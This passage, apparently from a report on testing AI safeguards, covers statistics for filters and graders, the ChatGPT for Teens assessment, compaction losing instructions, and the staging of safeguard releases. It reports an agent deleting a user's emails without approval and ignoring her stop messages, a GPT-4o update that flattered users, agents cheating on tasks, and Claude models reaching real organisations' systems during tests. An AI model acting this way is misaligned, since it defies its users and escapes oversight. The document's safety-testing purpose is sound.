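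An average across topics can also hide a weakness in one of them. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42 to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four strictest models answered.

### Why the cases behind a safeguard can't test it

Testing a filter on the messages that prompted someone to write it doesn't show how well it catches new ones. An engineer who starts with 50 reported messages will adjust the filter until it catches all 50, but a filter that blocked only exact copies of those messages would also score 50 out of 50 and catch nothing else. The 50 messages are still worth keeping as a regression test, which is rerun after later changes to check that they haven't broken anything.

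The team should set the real test cases aside before design begins and keep them from the people who build the filter. If one user's crisis appears in five wordings, all five should go in either the test set or the development set.

Even a sealed test set becomes less reliable when a team reuses it to compare versions of a safeguard. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a filter on the same 200 crises, and every version has a true miss rate of 3%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 70% chance that at least one version misses two cases or fewer, which looks like a miss rate of 1% or less. A team that releases that version because of its score is relying on a result that came from luck. The team should choose a version on one set of cases and then measure it once on another.

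A company's own test cases can make its filter look better than it is, even if none were copied from the filter's development data, because the same people devised both. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter built by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. On Verily's own 1,800 simulated messages, the filter missed 1% of crises and had a false alarm rate of 0.8%. On 794 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, its miss rate was similar, at 1.8%, but its false alarm rate was 14.1%.

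The messages in Verily's set probably explain part of that jump. More than nine in ten of its crisis messages stated the danger outright, and its harmless messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. Such harmless messages are much easier to tell from a crisis than a novelist's question about an overdose.

### Checking labels and graders

The labels used to score a filter can be wrong. Two clinicians reviewed the NVIDIA messages and changed about 7% of the labels, including 29 that they changed from unsafe to safe. A perfect filter scored against the original labels would have appeared to miss about 7% of crises, so those labels were too inaccurate to check a 2% limit on missed crises. At least two qualified people should label each case separately and settle their disagreements before anyone runs the filter.

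A program can check whether a banner appeared. Whether a chatbot's reply to someone in crisis was any good is a matter of judgement, and testers increasingly give that job to another language model with a scoring guide. The usual check on such a grader is how often it agrees with experts. Raw agreement is misleading when most replies are good, since two graders who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree on 82% of them by luck. Chance-corrected agreement is

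κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected from luck. Perfect agreement gives 1 and luck alone gives 0. If those two graders agree on 90% of replies, κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

The automated grader in VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, performed poorly at first. It gave the top mark, "Best Practice", to 88% of chatbot behaviour, while clinicians gave that mark to 46%, according to *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). Clinicians rated 7% "Actively Damaging", a mark the grader never used. The clinicians' ratings were not a reliable standard either, since they matched each other only 36% of the time on whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action.

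The designers then cut down the questions and put them in a structured order. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians using the newer guide, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and the automated graders. Much of the early disagreement therefore probably came from vague questions. That result applies only to this guide, though. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compared the automated grader with clinicians, notes that other studies found clinicians quite inconsistent when rating mental health chatbots.

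Agreement between automated graders is weaker evidence because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Marshall and colleagues took a majority vote of three models from different companies, so at least no single company's model determined the result.

Even a good grader can badly distort a small miss rate. If m is the true miss rate, s the share of misses that the grader spots, and w the share of good responses that it wrongly marks as misses, the measured miss rate is

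M = ms + (1 − m)w.

If a filter's true miss rate is 2%, and a grader catches 80% of the misses but wrongly marks 3% of good responses as misses, the measured miss rate will be about 4.5% (1.6% real misses plus 2.9% false ones). Most of the reported misses are the grader's errors, so a filter that meets its limit can appear to fail. A person should re-check every reported miss, and also a random sample of the passes to find misses the grader overlooked.

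### How many cases a test needs

A filter that gets through a test without a miss may still have a substantial miss rate. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A filter that misses 1% or more of the cases it should catch would get through 300 trials without a miss less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say that 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit, so supporting a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

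*Copewell* (2026) reports that a wellness app detected 30 crises out of 30. With only 30 cases, the app could still be missing up to about 10% of crises. The upper limit is actually higher, because some of the 30 scenarios were not crises but exaggerated expressions of frustration, which the developers included to test for false alarms. The developers acknowledge that the testing was internal and needs outside validation.

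The health company's 2% limit applies both to all crises and to those in which the user names a method, so it needs to test about 150 cases of the second kind alone, with no misses. But a filter that misses 1% of cases, comfortably within the limit, would fail this test more than three times out of four. In a larger test of about 970 cases with up to 12 misses allowed, a filter that misses 2% would pass only about 5% of the time, and one that misses 1% would pass about 80% of the time. The company has to set the number of cases and the number of allowed misses in advance, since adding cases until the result looks acceptable gives a bad filter many chances to pass.

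Independence is the assumption that testers most often break. Asking one question ten times is not like asking ten questions. In the test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, all 16 runs of a scenario sometimes gave the same result, so the last 15 added almost nothing. The effective number of trials is roughly

E = n / [1 + (k − 1)r],

where n is the total number of runs, k is the number of runs per question, and r measures how closely repeated runs agree, from 0 to 1. Thirty questions asked ten times each, with r at 0.8, are worth about 37 independent trials. A clean result then supports a miss rate below about 8%, whereas 300 different questions would have supported 1%.

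### Why most alarms can be false

Dangerous conversations are usually much rarer in real use than in a test set. If 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, a filter with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1% would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 9,999 safe ones.

| | Filter acts | Filter doesn't act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
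| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. For half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

The share of a filter's alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of dangerous cases in the traffic. Half of the messages in Verily's own test were crises, and 891 of the filter's 898 alarms (99%) were real. Nelson and colleagues calculated that this would fall to 72% if 2% of messages were crises. With the same error rates, about 1% of alarms would be real if 1 in 10,000 messages were a crisis. With the false alarm rate measured on the NVIDIA messages, only about 12% of alarms would be real even at a base rate of 2%.

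How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it shows a banner, 9,999 unneeded banners in a million conversations are a minor nuisance. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each alarm, finding 95 people takes about 336 hours of work. At OpenAI, for example, employees review all flagged content before anyone notifies a parent, and they aim to do it within an hour, according to Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families (Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A company that has people review every alarm has a strong reason to make its filter less sensitive, even though the filter would then miss more cases.

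### Comparing before and after

To tell whether a change made a safeguard better or worse, a team can run cases before and after it. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, which is the significance level. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, which is the test's power. For success rates of 33% and 23%, this becomes 7.84 × 0.398 / 0.01, or about 310 cases in each group. Smaller differences are much more expensive, and telling 33% from 28% takes about 1,300.

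Using the same cases in both tests usually helps, because an unusually hard case is then hard in both. The comparison depends only on the cases whose result changed. If b cases got worse and c got better, the difference is significant at the 5% level when (b − c)/√(b + c) is more than 1.96.

A change in refusal rate after a safeguard is added doesn't show that the safeguard caused it. When Marshall and colleagues re-ran four models within weeks, with identical questions and grading, three of them refused dangerous questions at rates that differed by 12 to 28 percentage points from the first run. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67% to 52%. A team that had added a filter to one of those models in the meantime could easily have attributed the shift to the filter. The developer can avoid this mistake by testing the old and new versions on the same day. Outsiders normally can't run the old version any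 more, but they can check whether results also shifted over the same period on accounts that didn't get the change.

### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested the product through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The nonprofit's October report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

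The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. About 1,000 of the later prompts tested age detection. For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers then ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch.

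The table's last column gives an approximate 95% range for each change, calculated as if the two sets of replies were separate samples of 201.

| Share of replies that offered | Before | After | Range for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −19 to −1 |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% | −19 to −1 |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −19 to +1 |
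| Any of these | 77% | 74% | −11 to +5 |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +1 to +13 |

A sample of 201 is well short of the 310 required by the formula, and a test of this size had only about a 60% chance of detecting a real fall from 33% to 23%. It still detected a fall, and a gap this large would turn up about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. The result is still evidence of a fall, but the small sample leaves its size very uncertain. A paired comparison would be better because the prompts were the same both times. About 20 more prompts lost a hotline than gained one, and that difference is significant unless more than about 100 of the 201 prompts gained or lost one.

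The improvement in the last row is about as well supported as the fall in hotlines. The share of replies with any resource may not have changed. With five measures, there is a fair chance one would look significant by luck.

The average also combines large changes in opposite directions. The share of responses that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% for prompts about substance use. About a dozen prompts would be enough to detect changes that large. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, which is the most worrying result in the assessment and one of the least certain. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 180 prompts in each period, and only some of the 201 prompts were about suicide or self-harm.

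After the launch, 26% of replies offered no resource, even though the psychiatrists had judged that all 201 prompts warranted one (not necessarily a hotline). On suicide and self-harm, 12% offered none, both before and after the launch. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures, which allows a miss rate of up to 5%. That minimum is open to dispute, but if the true miss rate were within it, sampling chance would not explain a rate of 26% in 201 cases.

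The evidence that the teen mode caused the decline is weak. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, and a ten-point shift is smaller than those Marshall and colleagues saw in three of four models. The institute also didn't calculate how well its graders agreed, which matters little for whether a reply named a hotline but more for judgements about quality.

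ChatGPT also gave crisis resources when they weren't needed. None of the 30 prompts about ADHD warranted one, but ChatGPT gave one in 27 cases, a false alarm rate of 90%. If advice to see a doctor counted as a resource here, as it did elsewhere in the assessment, some of those replies may have been sensible.

The test of parental alerts used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anything from under five minutes to an hour, and no alert arrived. The longer crisis tests produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

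OpenAI disputes this, arguing in a statement printed in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, so the tests wouldn't show whether alerts work as designed. It had told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours first, and it updated a help page to say so. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

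OpenAI has a point about the explanation, since the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, but its objection doesn't invalidate the result. Even if only six of the accounts had been linked long enough, the absence of alerts from those six would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 40% of such conversations trigger an alert. A few cases can be enough to show that a safeguard is bad, though not that it is good. The objection also concerns alerts to parents, so it doesn't explain why the chatbot's own replies left out hotlines.

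The age detection test is weaker than its 1,000 prompts suggest, because ChatGPT classifies accounts rather than prompts, so each account is only one trial. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, wrote as young teenagers for seven days and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version. Even if there were ten accounts, the system could still be one that moves a quarter of such accounts within a week. OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had strengthened age prediction and now keeps checking for new signals (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*), so these results may already be out of date.

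The institute takes money from companies whose products it assesses. Common Sense Media (2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest among its funders and says it keeps full editorial control. This conflict of interest could bias the institute for or against OpenAI, because the funders include both OpenAI's foundation and one of its main competitors. The published prompt counts and percentages are useful partly because readers can check the arithmetic without trusting the institute or its funders.

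### What developers should report

GovAI's 2026 proposals concern safeguards against biological misuse, but several would have helped with ChatGPT for Teens. Besides the false alarm rates and separate results for each deployment mentioned earlier, GovAI wants developers to all run the same benchmarks and break down the results by type of risk. It also wants them to report in a standard way how easy a safeguard is to bypass and what the model can do once it has been bypassed.

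Each set of safeguards needs separate results because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to the public, paying businesses and vetted researchers. GovAI also wants companies to say how their requirements tighten as models become more capable, and how they reassess a safeguard after new findings.

Companies could start on all of this now, but it would not give them a standard for deciding whether a safeguard is good enough. Most tests cover only the model, and GovAI notes that they leave out other protections such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI sketches a preliminary way to combine results for the full set of protections into "safeguard levels".

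A standard also needs a pass mark, and people disagree about how much useful work a safeguard may block. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on routine biology tasks and on tasks with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates varied so much between companies that the study found no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. It also argues that a chatbot open to everyone and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard. A shared test would therefore need several pass marks and somebody with the authority to set them.

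When a shared test set is public, developers can train their models on it, deliberately or not. Keeping it secret makes it hard for outsiders to check. In biology, publishing the dangerous questions might also help someone misuse a model.

The most developed reporting standard, *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers how developers should report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The tests it covers measure what a model could help someone do, so a developer could report them in full detail without saying how often its safeguards would stop that person.

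## Testing the whole system after the change

The health company's crisis filter may do well when tested alone and still fail in the finished product, where it runs alongside a system prompt, an older filter and a program that shortens long conversations. Any of these can stop the crisis filter from working, and it can interfere with them.

### Why a safeguard that works alone can fail in place

Two sensible rules can conflict. Suppose a robotaxi already pulls over to the kerb when a sensor fails, and an engineer adds a rule that it must never stop in a cycle lane. On a street where the cycle lane runs along the kerb, the car can't obey both rules, and what it does depends on which one the software checks first. If the engineer tests the new rule only with every sensor working, the tests won't reveal the conflict.

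Adding a safeguard can remove existing ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks dangerous actions, and users can add blocking rules in plain English. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a user's list replaces the built-in list unless it includes a certain placeholder. Someone who adds one rule about database changes and forgets the placeholder discards every built-in rule on that list, including those covering releases to a live product. Testing only the new rule won't reveal the loss, because that rule will still pass.

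Other safeguards fail because real use includes a condition that the test lacked, such as a very long session. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers relevant to validating AI agents by their main concern. In 105 papers, that concern was how an agent behaves on its tasks, while in only 14 it was whether the agent keeps behaving acceptably over time. These counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. The paper also argues that tests of separate parts support weaker conclusions for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent's failures often come from interactions among its planning, memory, tools and users.

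A product with n safeguards has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so one with 12 safeguards has 66. A thirteenth safeguard adds 12 new pairs, which a team can test in a day or two. If the team instead adds ten safeguards before testing any of them in place, it has 165 new pairs to test and will probably skip most of them. Testing in pairs also misses any failure that occurs only when three safeguards interact.

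### Regression tests

After each change, the team should run a regression test on the whole product. The test should include cases that each existing safeguard must catch, ordinary tasks that users rely on, and the cases that caused any past incidents.

A regression test can only detect damage to something it measures. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less wordy by adding an instruction to its system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers, usually, to 100. Staff had tested the instruction for several weeks before its release on 16 April and found no regressions. After the release, engineers investigating complaints about quality ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

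That instruction was about brevity, but a safety instruction such as "never state a dose" could cause similar damage. Reliably detecting a drop that small takes thousands of test cases.

### Removing one component at a time

The engineers found the drop by ablation, which means removing one component at a time, rerunning the tests, and restoring it before removing the next. A prompt with 20 lines needs 21 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each line removed. The results show which lines do harm and which appear to do nothing.

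A component that appears to do nothing may still matter. Suppose two filters catch exactly the same dangerous messages. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a team could conclude that it needs neither and delete both. After deleting one component, the team has to repeat the tests on what is left.

To find out whether two changes interact, a team can test four versions of the product: the old one, one with each change alone, and one with both. The size of the interaction is

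I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither),

where R is whatever the team is measuring. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to be more supportive and also to keep its answers short. It measures how often the chatbot answers a dangerous question without a warning. The rate is 4% in the old version, 5% with the first change, 6% with the second and 15% with both. If the effects simply added up, the last figure would be 7%, so the interaction adds 8 percentage points. Perhaps the chatbot drops the warning to save space and keeps the encouragement.

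Testing every combination of changes soon becomes a lot of work, because five changes need 32 versions. It's less work to test the version with all five and, if it does worse than the old one, remove the changes one at a time.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested several changes to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and each looked beneficial on its own. It combined them into one update, which passed the company's review. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

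OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores for the model's replies. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

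Invented numbers show how this could happen without any one change looking bad. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while new signals based on what users like give them 5 and 9. If w is the new signals' share of the total weight, the honest reply's lead is

L = 3(1 − w) − 4w = 3 − 7w.

Adding one new signal with a 25% share leaves the honest reply 1.25 points ahead of the flattering one. Adding a second signal with another 25% share puts it 0.5 points behind, so training then favours flattery. A team that tested each signal separately would have approved both.

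The review had several parts, and none of them stopped the update:

- **Offline evaluations**, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had research under way on related problems.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users.
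- **A/B tests**, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, suggested that people liked it.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

The A/B tests were especially ill-suited to finding this fault. Their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the update had just begun using as a reward signal. If users tend to like flattery, a more flattering model will score better on such a test.

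OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were good, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear to staff, who edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then changed its review so that problems with model behaviour can block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

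These are sensible changes, although OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, blocking each one would hold up many good updates, and managers would soon start ignoring the testers again. A less disruptive rule would be to run a small test before launch whenever a tester complains. For sycophancy, a tester could describe 50 bad plans to the old and new models, once as the user's own idea and once as a rival's, and count how often each model rates a plan higher when it is the user's. That would take an afternoon, and it might well have found a fault that staff could see within two days of release.

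### Long sessions

Most tests of a chatbot or agent are short, but some faults appear only after hours of use. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that users could resume old sessions faster. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. A bug made it clear that reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive.

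The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments masked the bug when engineers tried to reproduce it, and finding the cause took more than a week. To expose the bug, a test had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue for several turns. Test software can usually skip the hour by moving the clock forward. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

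Long sessions can also fill a language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. When a session nears this limit, the agent's software typically has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can remove safety instructions.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rules were lost when an agent's work was repeatedly summarized during long programming tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries left out more because each one drew on the last,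 and nothing restored a rule once it was lost.

The average number of rules left out per summary varied widely by model: 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, so a team has to measure how many rules its own model leaves out.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build by rereading its own files, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation. Ordinary regression tests can therefore miss the problem. Compacting conversations earlier, and so more often, made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The lost rules didn't explain the agents' cheating in these experiments, though,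 because it began before the first compaction.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost hundreds of emails after an instruction she gave to OpenClaw disappeared in this way. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act on its user's computer and accounts. The instruction asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

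The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. By Yue's account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the resulting summary left out the instruction. The agent started deleting emails. Yue sent four messages by phone between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ranging from a question about what it was doing to "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

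Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying they had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" they could find but might have missed one.

An experiment supports Yue's account. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox, the ability to delete emails and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, and deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 afterwards.

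The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%). When the summary lost the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 28 of 75 sessions (37%). The difference is large, although the sessions probably provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would, because they combined 20 random starting points with five versions of the scripted message.

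When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Losing the instruction was therefore only part of the problem, because an agent can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

A permission that software enforces outside the model still applies if the model loses an instruction. If Yue's agent had logged in to the mailbox with an account that could read messages but not delete them, losing the instruction wouldn't have led to any deletions. The agent could still have listed the emails it proposed to delete.

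Claude Code offers both kinds of protection. A user can type "don't push until I review", where pushing means sending code to a shared store, and in auto mode the classifier will block attempts to push. But the classifier gets that boundary from the conversation, so compaction can remove it for both the classifier and the model at once. This is the kind of common-mode failure that engineers found in plants. For a durable guarantee, Anthropic recommends a permission rule that makes the program always ask the user first or always refuse. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules, and instructions in a prompt don't change what it allows.

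OpenClaw has similar controls, but by default it runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. The project says this default is intentional for a personal assistant, but advises users to start with the smallest access that works. After the deletions, Yue's agent generated an apology and said it had saved a "hard rule" to get approval first, but that rule was another piece of text for the model to follow.

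Enforced permissions also have gaps. One of OpenClaw's block lists matches only the exact name of a command and doesn't inspect the text passed to it, so a rule that blocks one way of deleting files may not block others. Approval prompts work only if the user reads them. Users may not read a single prompt listing 200 emails for deletion carefully enough, and they would give almost no attention to 200 separate prompts.

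Wang and colleagues tested a compromise in which a small model reads each user message, saves any constraints in a separate list and adds the list back after compaction. The list kept more than 90% of constraints, and the main model then complied on 93 to 96% of test questions. That's a large improvement and would be good enough for preferences such as "answer in French", but a failure rate of 4 to 7% is much too high for irreversible deletions.

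### A test that would have exposed the fault

If the small inbox never triggered compaction, testing on it could not have revealed the problem. If the software compacts the session after T tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and an average email takes m tokens, the first compaction comes after about T/m emails. With a limit of 100,000 tokens and 500 tokens per email, that is 200 emails. Repeated tests on an inbox of 50 such emails, in separate sessions, would not show how the agent behaves after compaction.

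A suitable test would go like this:

1. Copy the real mailbox, or fill a dummy one with at least as many emails, so that the session goes through several compactions.
2. Give the agent the same permissions over the copy that it will have over the original, including permission to delete.
3. State the instruction once, at the start. After that, send only neutral messages such as "continue".
4. Count deletions in the mail server's log, not from the agent's own report. One deletion without approval is a failure.
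5. In some runs, have the agent start an approved deletion and send "stop" from a phone partway through. Count how many more emails disappear.
6. Repeat the whole test at least ten times.

Repeating the test matters because the agent won't fail every time. If it deletes emails in 30% of sessions, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, but ten independent runs have only about a 3% chance of all missing it. Showing that the agent is safe to use with an important inbox takes far more runs.

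If the owner adds an enforced permission, it needs a different test. An agent that obeys its instructions never tries to delete anything, so it never triggers the block. The tester should remove the instruction, tell the agent to delete everything in the copy and check that every email is still there. The tester should also ask the agent to try other ways of deleting the emails, such as writing a script.

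### Making other tests realistic

For every kind of AI system, a test should include events that will happen in service, haven't yet happened in testing, and could plausibly defeat the safeguard. These events differ between systems.

| System | What a quick test often lacks | How to include it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Conversations with hundreds of messages, and every filter switched on | Replay long conversations, with identifying details removed, through the complete product |
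| Software agent | Large amounts of data and permission to change it | Use a disposable copy with the same permissions |
| Robotaxi | Failed sensors, bad weather and drivers who react to the car | Simulate them, then disable sensors one at a time on a closed track |
| Medical monitor | Several alarms at once and staff who are busy elsewhere | Run a simulated ward with real nurses and no patients |
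| Industrial plant | Start-up, shutdown and maintenance | Trigger the safeguard on a simulator in each of these states |

Teams are more tempted to leave out real permissions than any other test condition, because an agent with permission to delete data may delete it during the test. Removing the permission makes the test safe, but the test then can't show whether the agent would delete data it shouldn't. The team can give the agent a copy of the data instead, but it also has to check that the agent can't reach the original.

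### Checking isolation directly

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during tests that should have been offline. The models' prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic also criticised its models' behaviour, but it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked.

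Everyone involved had relied on a description of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been depending largely on one layer of protection, the configuration. The company then searched its own recent tests and found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the test environment.

Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also tell the model to look for a way out of the environment, under close supervision, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second isolated environment. Prompts should not state that the model has no internet access. They should tell it not to use the internet, because that instruction still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open.

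The basic check is a script inside the test environment that tries to contact an outside server the testers own, using every route the machine has. The test starts only if all the attempts fail. The testers should first run the script on a machine that is online, where it ought to succeed, because a broken script would report every machine as isolated. They also need to repeat the check before each test, in case somebody has changed a setting since the last one.

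## Releasing a safeguard in stages and withdrawing it

Even a realistic test contains only the events that somebody thought to include, so a safeguard can pass every test and still go wrong with real users. A staged release limits how many users a fault can affect. After the offline tests, the team runs the safeguard in shadow mode, recording its decisions on live traffic without letting them take effect. The team then switches it on for a small group of users and widens the group if nothing goes wrong.

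| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Misses and false alarms on labelled cases, including dangerous ones | Problems with kinds of message that nobody thought to include |
| Shadow mode | How often the safeguard would act on real traffic, and whether it is slow or crashes | How people react when it acts |
| Small enforcing group | Users' reactions, and clashes with the rest of the product | Harms too rare for a group that size, or too slow to appear in time |
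| Wider release | Rarer harms, and problems under full load | What would have happened without the safeguard, once everyone has it |

A patch that has gone through expedited review may have to skip shadow mode, but it can usually still go to a small group first, if only for an hour.

### What shadow mode shows

Shadow mode is good at finding false alarms that nobody anticipated. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for signs that an AI agent has fabricated its output. One of its rules flags repeated text, and on the first live run it flagged a star-rating field that about ten of the agent's sources legitimately shared. The offline test had included only four harmless cases, none of which set off the rule. If the checker had been enforcing its decisions, the same false alarm would have recurred every day.

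The developers fixed the rule that day, and the checker then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. That is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it raises false alarms on fewer than about one day in nine. The 26 days provide no evidence about misses, because a checker that had silently stopped working would also have raised no alarms.

Misses are hard to find in shadow mode, even when the safeguard processes many conversations. At its stricter setting, the health company's crisis filter leaves about 47,400 of the day's 50,000 conversations unflagged, and two of those are crises. A reviewer picking from them at random would have to read about 24,000 to find one crisis. It is much quicker to read the conversations where the filter disagrees with an older filter or a stronger model, but this won't find crises that both systems miss.

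Shadow mode also can't show what happens after the safeguard acts. Suppose an engineer wants a robotaxi to brake when its software predicts a collision within three seconds instead of two. In shadow mode, the cars can log each time the new rule would have braked, and engineers can judge how many of those stops were needed. The log can't show whether the driver behind would have stopped in time, because the taxi didn't brake at that moment. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI that helps diagnose disease from tissue samples, describes a similar limit. Running such a tool silently can measure its accuracy and speed, but can't establish that it saves pathologists time, changes their decisions or helps patients.

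Hiding the output protects people from untested decisions. In an evaluation of AI for chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, radiologists could not see the system's findings, and the results were used to choose its settings and prepare a safety case (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*).

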